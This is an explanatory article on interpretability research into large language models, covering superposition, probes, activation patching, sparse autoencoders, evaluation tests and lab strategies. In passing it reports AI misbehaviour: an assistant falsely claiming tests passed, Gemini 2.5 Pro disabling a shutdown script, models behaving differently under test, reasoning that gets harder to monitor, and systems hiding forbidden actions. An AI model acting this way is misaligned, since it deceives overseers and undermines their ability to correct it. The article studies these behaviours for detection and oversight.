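# Interpretability of large language models and what transparency at scale requires

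## What is inside a large language model and what can be measured there

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating this to produce answers, essays and computer programs. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in the network to improve its predictions, but they do not write the rules it uses to translate or do arithmetic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms from the numbers inside the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,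 compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design in detail. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". A fixed procedure first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a set vocabulary. A table then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. The layers do all the processing, and each has two parts.

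The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel. For the position $i$, a head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

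where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has set. The $a_{ij}$ determine where information comes from; the matrices determine what the head copies. In the example, a head working at the final "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and bring over information about the country. Positions cannot draw on later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model's next token comes from there.

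The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. Neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the stream $x$ and a vector of input weights, then applies a nonlinear function $g$ to get its activation $n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$. It then adds $n_u w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the stream. So each neuron responds to a pattern in the stream and writes one fixed vector, scaled according to how well the pattern matches.

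After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest score. Because each component only adds to the stream, that score is the sum of one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector (leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation). The term for the original vector can reflect only which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". This breakdown is useful, but it shows only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may have a term near zero and still affect the score a great deal by changing what later layers compute.

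The newest large models depart from this textbook design. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, replaces the plain running total with "attention residuals". *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula: the input to layer $l$ is $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$, where $v_0$ is the token's vector, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax. The standard design weights every earlier layer equally. DeepSeek V4 changes the same part of the network by widening it, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Raschka puts the added training cost of attention residuals at about 4%, for a small but consistent gain in performance. The drawback for interpretability may be larger, because a layer's output now reaches different later layers at different strengths, which also vary with the input, so tools that assume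 a plain sum need reworking.

### Every number is available, and that is not enough

A running model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. These are the stream vectors, the neuron values, and the $a_{ij}$ of the attention heads, which people confusingly call attention weights.

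*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report for the model of the same name, puts the model's size at 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses about 104 billion of them to process each token, because it divides its MLP layers into 896 "experts" and selects only 16 each time. The *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168. Counting one stream vector per layer, there are about 667,000 activations per token, not counting neurons. A prompt that filled the model's million-token context would produce about 700 billion.

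Anyone who holds the weights can record all of these exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a single number in the residual stream has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues show that if the whole stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, each individual number would change but the model would behave identically. Studying whole vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Towards Monosemanticity* that researchers cannot search or list such a space unless they can break it into parts that can be understood separately.

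The algorithm itself may also be unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the model's behaviour. This is a reason to start with individual neurons rather than individual numbers in the stream. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several inputs that seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a vision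 model, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers therefore use a second unit of analysis, the feature, which is a direction or unit inside the network that corresponds to one describable property of the input or of the computation. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and did not commit to any of them.

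The same work is the main source for the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The network stores the feature values as one vector of two numbers, $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. To read feature $i$ back, it takes the dot product $h \cdot w_i$ and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). The dot product of any two of the directions $w_i$ is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its value from the readings of the other two, an unwanted effect called interference.

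| Feature values | Stored vector | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one of the three features is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are equally active, both are recovered at half strength. A weak feature active alongside a strong one is lost. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of reading the vector could distinguish this case from an empty input.

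The arrangement is useful only when features are sparse, or rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. Training can find such arrangements without help. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, it kept them all and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

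Real transformers are also short of dimensions, which is a reason to expect superposition in them. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Still, superposition in large models is a hypothesis. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how well the idea describes real neurons. Sparse autoencoders are based on this hypothesis. They are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

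Polysemantic neurons can arise without any overlap between features, so finding them does not show that features overlap. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. In their example, a single on/off neuron must help predict the next token in four equally common situations that never coincide, each with a different correct token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron.

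### Reading, removing and replacing

Whatever the unit, researchers do three basic things with it. The first is to read it, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations, such as whether a text is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a nonlinear readout may still recover it. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU explains about 99% when each is active only 1% of the time.

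The second operation is ablation, which means switching off a unit or direction to see what changes. A researcher can do this by setting its value to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to a value it took on some other input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting it to zero can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally. If a neuron's value is always near 5, zero is an extreme setting, and a collapse in performance may reflect the disruption to later layers more than the loss of anything the neuron contributed.

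Replacing or adding activations is the third. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, one overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) lays out the usual procedure, which on the earlier example would go like this:

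1. Run "The capital of France is" and save the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run "The capital of Italy is", the corrupted run, and note how far the score for "Paris" lies below the score for "Rome".
3. Run the Italian prompt again, but at one layer and one position paste in the saved vector from the French run. Let the remaining layers compute as normal.
4. Measure how far "Paris" has gained on "Rome", then repeat for other layers and positions.

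A large gain means that the pasted vector carried information about the country and that later layers used it. The effect should appear at the position of the country's name in early layers and at the last position in late ones.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour, often a feature's direction multiplied by a strength. If superposition holds, steering has side effects. In the table's first row, only feature 1 is active. Adding $w_2$ to that row's vector gives the second row, where feature 2 appears and the reading of feature 1 drops by half. Ablation also has side effects. Removing everything along $w_2$ from the first row's vector lowers the reading of feature 1 from 1 to 0.75, although feature 2 was never active.

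Researchers accept these complications because reading activations alone cannot show what information a network uses. When a model does a sum posed in French, its activations may well encode that the prompt is in French, and a probe would find this whether or not the language affects the answer. An intervention can test whether it does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) writes an ablation as $M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}))$, the output of the model $M$ on the input $x$ when the experimenter sets the activation $a$ to $\tilde{a}$, regardless of what the network would have computed. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from that change. For this reason, Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features and require interventions for claims near the top.

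An intervention measures an effect only for the inputs tested and the value the experimenter chose. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because another component may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

### Internals, behaviour and written reasoning

Most people who study a model look only at its behaviour, varying the inputs and recording the outputs without examining its activations. This requires no access to the weights and is enough for many purposes. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every input anyone has tried. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On photographs that show the fishermen's fingers, such a model scores as well as one that recognises fish.

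Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output, which the network produces token by token like any other text. It can affect what the model writes next, because later tokens can draw on it through attention. In an example on Hugging Face's page for Kimi K3, the reasoning lists five random numbers, the answer gives the first three, and the model should be able to supply the other two when the user asks for them. The model can use the text as a notepad, but the text does not record the computation that produced it. Other evidence is needed to test whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network does and not only what seems plausible.

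A model's internal states can hold content that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", and its visible output was the count. The researchers read the residual stream with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, averaged over many contexts. The words near the top of the list included "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked the progress of the count. These words are the tool's rendering of a vector. The tool can only show concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

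## What has to be known, and what evidence would be enough

How much someone needs to know about a network depends on what they want to claim about it. For example, researchers read words out of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state while it counted to five. Those words are reasonable evidence that the state represented being halfway through, weak evidence about why the model wrote each number, and no evidence that the model is safe.

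Suppose a developer catches a coding assistant reporting that all tests passed when it never ran them. The developer might want to establish any of four things, each harder than the one before.

### Four claims about one model

The easiest claim to support is that the activations represent a property the developer already has in mind, such as the fact that the tests never ran in this transcript. The developer needs some labelled examples and a linear probe, and has to cover only that property, on the kinds of input where the detector will operate. If the probe is only meant to raise an alarm, faithfulness hardly matters. It can detect a side effect of skipping tests, as long as the two occur together. Missed cases or false alarms on new transcripts would refute the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes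 are "really boring" and that they work.

Explaining why the model wrote "all tests passed" on that occasion is harder. The explanation has to cover whatever led from the prompt to the sentence, though it can ignore the rest of the network. It must name causes, so a side effect is no longer enough. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field requires explanations to be causal and open to refutation. An intervention refutes the explanation if changing the supposed cause doesn't change the answer.

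Researchers can also test an explanation of a model's behaviour by changing its prompt instead of its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a terminal. The instructions warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished them all, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute priority. After that, the model always complied. The result is strong evidence against a strong drive to stay running, at least on those prompts. It is weaker evidence against a weak drive, which a clear instruction might outweigh.

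The developer may also suspect that faked test reports are not the only fault. With no labelled property or single answer to explain, the search has to cover much of the model and many kinds of input. Each finding can be rough, since someone will check it by other means. Judging the search as a whole is difficult, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company he runs, in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. A search that misses a planted fault was not thorough. Success is encouraging, but a planted fault may be easier to spot than one that arose in ordinary training.

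The hardest claim to establish is that a certain kind of problem doesn't exist, for example that nothing in the assistant will make it fake a result on any input. This claim covers the whole network and everything anyone might type into it, and one counterexample refutes it. The explanation would have to be almost perfectly faithful, because the problem could be in whatever it leaves out. An older proposal, "enumerative safety", was to list every type of feature and check that none is dangerous. One of the speakers in *Charbel-Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* objects that nobody has properly specified the procedure. Even a complete list would not show what individually harmless features do in combination.

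Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reader suggested that if an explanation captures 99.9% of a model, we could run the explanation in place of the model and discard the remaining 0.1%, where deception might hide. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts it addresses. A third doubted that the "explained" portion would be free of hidden information, since the exact values of activations can carry information that the explanation's labels don't mention. The idea is sound in principle, but nobody is close to being able to try it.

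### Five tests of an explanation

Whatever the claim, researchers have a handful of general ways to test the explanation behind it.

One is reconstruction. If an explanation splits an activation vector $x$ into parts that people understand, the parts should add up to something close to $x$. A common score is the fraction of variance left unexplained,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

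where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\bar{x}$ is the average vector and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many inputs. A more demanding version puts $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually grade this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now regret relying on such scores, because they could not say what an error that is lower, but still not zero, was worth. A perfect score wouldn't prove understanding either. A copy of $x$ has no error and explains nothing.

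Ablation tests whether the parts named in an explanation produce the behaviour, which should disappear when they are removed and survive when everything else is. The strictness of the test depends on what replaces the removed activations. An average over similar prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, while an average over general training text removes that too. Causal scrubbing, which is stricter still, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the explanation says a head passes on only the name of the country, replacing its output on "The capital of France is" with its output on "The currency of France is" should not affect the model's answer. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, reports that every existing technique scores exactly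 zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and a claim that a circuit is "faithful" means little unless it specifies which test the circuit passed.

An explanation should also predict activity on new text. Someone who thinks a neuron responds to legal language, for example, should be able to read a new page and predict how active the neuron will be. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a failure involving BERT, an early language model. Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. The pattern didn't hold on a different dataset, where the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

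Another test is to compare an interpretability method with a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The DeepMind team had also predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Such comparisons measure an explanation's usefulness more than its truth, because a correct explanation can still be worse for detection than a cruder method.

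The easiest check is to run the method on a network with random weights, where it ought to fail. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier, did badly on this check. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite an experiment in which the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so most of what the maps showed was not something the network had learned.

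An alarm may only need to predict well on new text and beat the baseline. Explaining why the model gave an answer also requires interventions. None of the five tests can show that a problem is absent, because each covers only inputs that somebody chose.

### Do errors multiply across layers?

A good score on every layer does not guarantee a good account of the whole network. Suppose a network has 60 layers, an explanation captures 95% of what each one does, and only the captured share passes on to the next. What survives to the end is

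$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

or about 5%. To keep 95% from end to end, the explanation would have to capture more than 99.9% of every layer.

Real errors need not multiply like this. The calculation treats the network as a chain in which everything passes through every link, but a transformer's layers add to the residual stream, so earlier contributions can bypass later layers. Suppose instead that each of the 60 layers writes a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and that the explanation misses a piece of each with squared length 0.05. If the missed pieces are also at right angles to one another, their squared lengths add. The full sum has squared length 60, the missing part has $60 \times 0.05 = 3$, and the explanation still captures 95%. If all the missed pieces point the same way, however, the missing part has squared length $60^2 \times 0.05 = 180$, three times that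 of the full sum.

Later layers may also absorb or amplify errors. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep largely the same behaviour when someone removes entire layers, which suggests that later layers can absorb errors. But a small error can also grow if it switches on a neuron that was just below its threshold. Researchers therefore can't calculate the end-to-end figure from the figures for single layers, and have to replace all the layers with the explanation at once and measure what happens.

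Even that figure is an average. The missing 5% might be noise spread evenly over all inputs, or it might include a rule that applies to one prompt in a million. The score would be almost the same in both cases, but anyone trying to show that a model has no hidden fault needs to know which one is true.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bets that within five to ten years the field will have an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

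Amodei argues that behaviour is poor evidence about whether a system is deceptive, because a deceptive system would behave well when watched. He compares behavioural testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Looking inside the model might reveal the deception. He considers this urgent because he forecasts that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. As evidence of progress, he cites recent work on circuits and the more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% or less of the total.

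The 2027 target is to find most, but not necessarily all, of a model's unknown problems. It is hard to say what would meet this target, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Auditors could be scored on how many planted flaws they find, but the essay sets no pass mark.

Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely. The October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes interpretability as an important part of the company's alignment assessments, with evidence from it in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the same update, Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective, and none of the remaining goals is a dated target for interpretability. Regular use doesn't establish that the methods reliably find most problems, and outsiders can't easily judge from published reports whether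 they do. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession in a September 2026 essay that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Complete understanding or useful parts

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, but explains a change of mind in the 2025 essay. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its words but would struggle to fake its thoughts. Nanda thinks this holds black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, there is no ground truth to check them against, and they can't show that deception is absent. Nanda takes high reliability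 to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for superintelligent systems. Nanda is unsure about this forecast, particularly if AI systems start doing the research themselves.

Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect checks. This works to the extent that the checks miss different problems. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, and still 10% if they miss the same ones. Internal checks are attractive partly because they might miss different problems from behavioural ones.

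One reader objected that the black-box methods had looked good in experiments on models that hadn't been trained very hard to seem friendly. Commercial chatbots get far more of that training, so their outputs may reveal less. Nanda agreed in principle, and events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. The 2025 essay rated reading a model's written reasoning as an easier win than interpretability. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this easier alternative gets worse, the need for internal methods grows, even though the methods themselves are no more reliable than before.

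By December 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give several reasons. Dictionary methods leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. And modern models work through long chains of sampled text and tool calls, which are much harder to trace than a single prediction. The team now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest method first. For example, to work towards detecting hidden goals in future systems, it might try to extract one that other researchers have trained into a current model. The team's favourite illustration is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts reduced the model's tendency to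 act differently under test, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

Stand-in tasks can mislead, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that if internal methods must always beat simple black-box baselines, the work that survives will be whatever improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a prediction can serve as the task. If researchers think they know why a model deceives, they should be able to name a small change to the prompt that stops it.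 This protects work on understanding that soon becomes useful, but it does little for a theory that might take twenty years to become useful, and the team says it wants results within about ten.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale the mechanistic programme down. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. They doubt that anyone could summarise a frontier model's terabytes of weights in a paragraph, because if that were possible, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. Any summary would also leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. Their evidence includes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task, and these components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

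The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that one person could hold a whole model in mind. It is a much weaker objection to explaining one answer, which may depend on a small part of the network. Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, also works on internals, by finding and editing patterns of activity across many neurons. In practice it is close to the probing and steering that the DeepMind team tries first.

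*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for complete understanding because partial methods are limited. It compares them to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives a little information, but a real debugger often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Future systems may also differ a lot from current ones, and a fix is more likely to carry over if people know why it works. As a sign of progress, the essay contrasts a 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with newer circuits that explain behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. It concedes that the comparison is not like for like, because the newer circuits come from small models trained to be readable. The plan is to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the lessons from that to attempt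 GPT-2.

One commenter replied that even if the aim is only to answer any specific question about a model, given plenty of time, a perfect answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. A complete explanation of a single output therefore includes a claim of absence, which is hard to prove. If researchers settle for less than perfection, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter defended the programme because developers who train a model against a partial warning signal may teach it to avoid triggering the signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

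Anthropic's team has since moved towards the pragmatic side. It used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team's priorities now include tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, neither of which requires proof that a model has no hidden problems.

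## Learned dictionaries of features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the overlapping directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE learns from activations without labelled examples. It produces a dictionary of directions, and people or language models must then work out what each one means.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first record activation vectors, usually the residual stream at one layer, while the language model reads a large amount of text. Given one such vector $x$, the SAE's encoder computes an activation for each of $F$ features:

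$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $F$ is the dictionary size, usually many times the number of dimensions of $x$. Training sets the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

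$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i\, \lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by making every activation tiny and every direction long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to one of Anthropic's commercial models.

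The superposition example used three directions 120 degrees apart, and these can also serve as a small dictionary. Suppose direction 1, $(1, 0)$, stands for French text and direction 2, $(-0.5, 0.87)$, stands for legal language. In this example, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A French legal document then has the vector $(1,0)+(-0.5,0.87)=(0.5,0.87)$.

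| Text | Dictionary | Feature activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3 entries | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| French legal | 3 entries | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| French legal | 4 entries | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A better encoder could set features 1 and 2 both to 1 for the French legal document, which would eliminate the error but give a penalty of 0.2. The last row adds a fourth entry that points along $(0.5, 0.87)$, with an encoder that doubles each dot product and subtracts 1. This single feature reconstructs the document with a penalty of only 0.1. If French legal documents are common enough, training will give them their own entry, even though we built the data from two separate features.

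The penalty also biases the activations downwards. In the first row, an activation of 0.95 gives a loss of $0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975$, slightly lower than the loss of $0.1$ at the correct value of 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by dropping the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their "TopK" encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

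Large dictionaries also develop dead features, entries that stop activating on any input during training. Both teams counted a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

Because there are too many features to label by hand, a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A label can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scored well. Using a feature as an alarm for a concept requires checking both that the concept is present when the feature is active and that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton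 and colleagues found the first easier to check.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Until 2024 it was unclear whether the method would work beyond small models. Templeton and colleagues then trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they were never active on the test sample. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million live features, so the "30 million features" in Amodei's essay seems to count all dictionary entries, most of which were dead.

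One live feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other coding errors. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Another feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Setting this feature to ten times its normal maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the features' directions, at least for the handful of features the team examined closely.

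The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with $N$ live features had an even chance of including a concept that made up slightly less than one in $N$ tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. Someone reading a list of feature labels would not see a concept without its own feature, though the activations may still encode it through a combination of more general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

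Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. Changing the starting weights and adding a term to the training loss kept dead features to 7%, compared with up to 90% in runs without such measures.

They also measured how much GPT-4's performance dropped when it ran on the reconstructions. The usual score compares this drop with the drop from setting the whole residual stream to zero, and by that standard the dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance. However, zeroing the stream harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For a more informative comparison, the team estimated how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructions in place, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. This is a large drop from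 replacing the activations at just one layer.

Larger dictionaries reduce error but may not eliminate it. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features. The team's formulas for how error falls with dictionary size also fitted much better when they included a fixed amount of error that remains at any size. This remaining error might be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

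### The persona feature behind emergent misalignment

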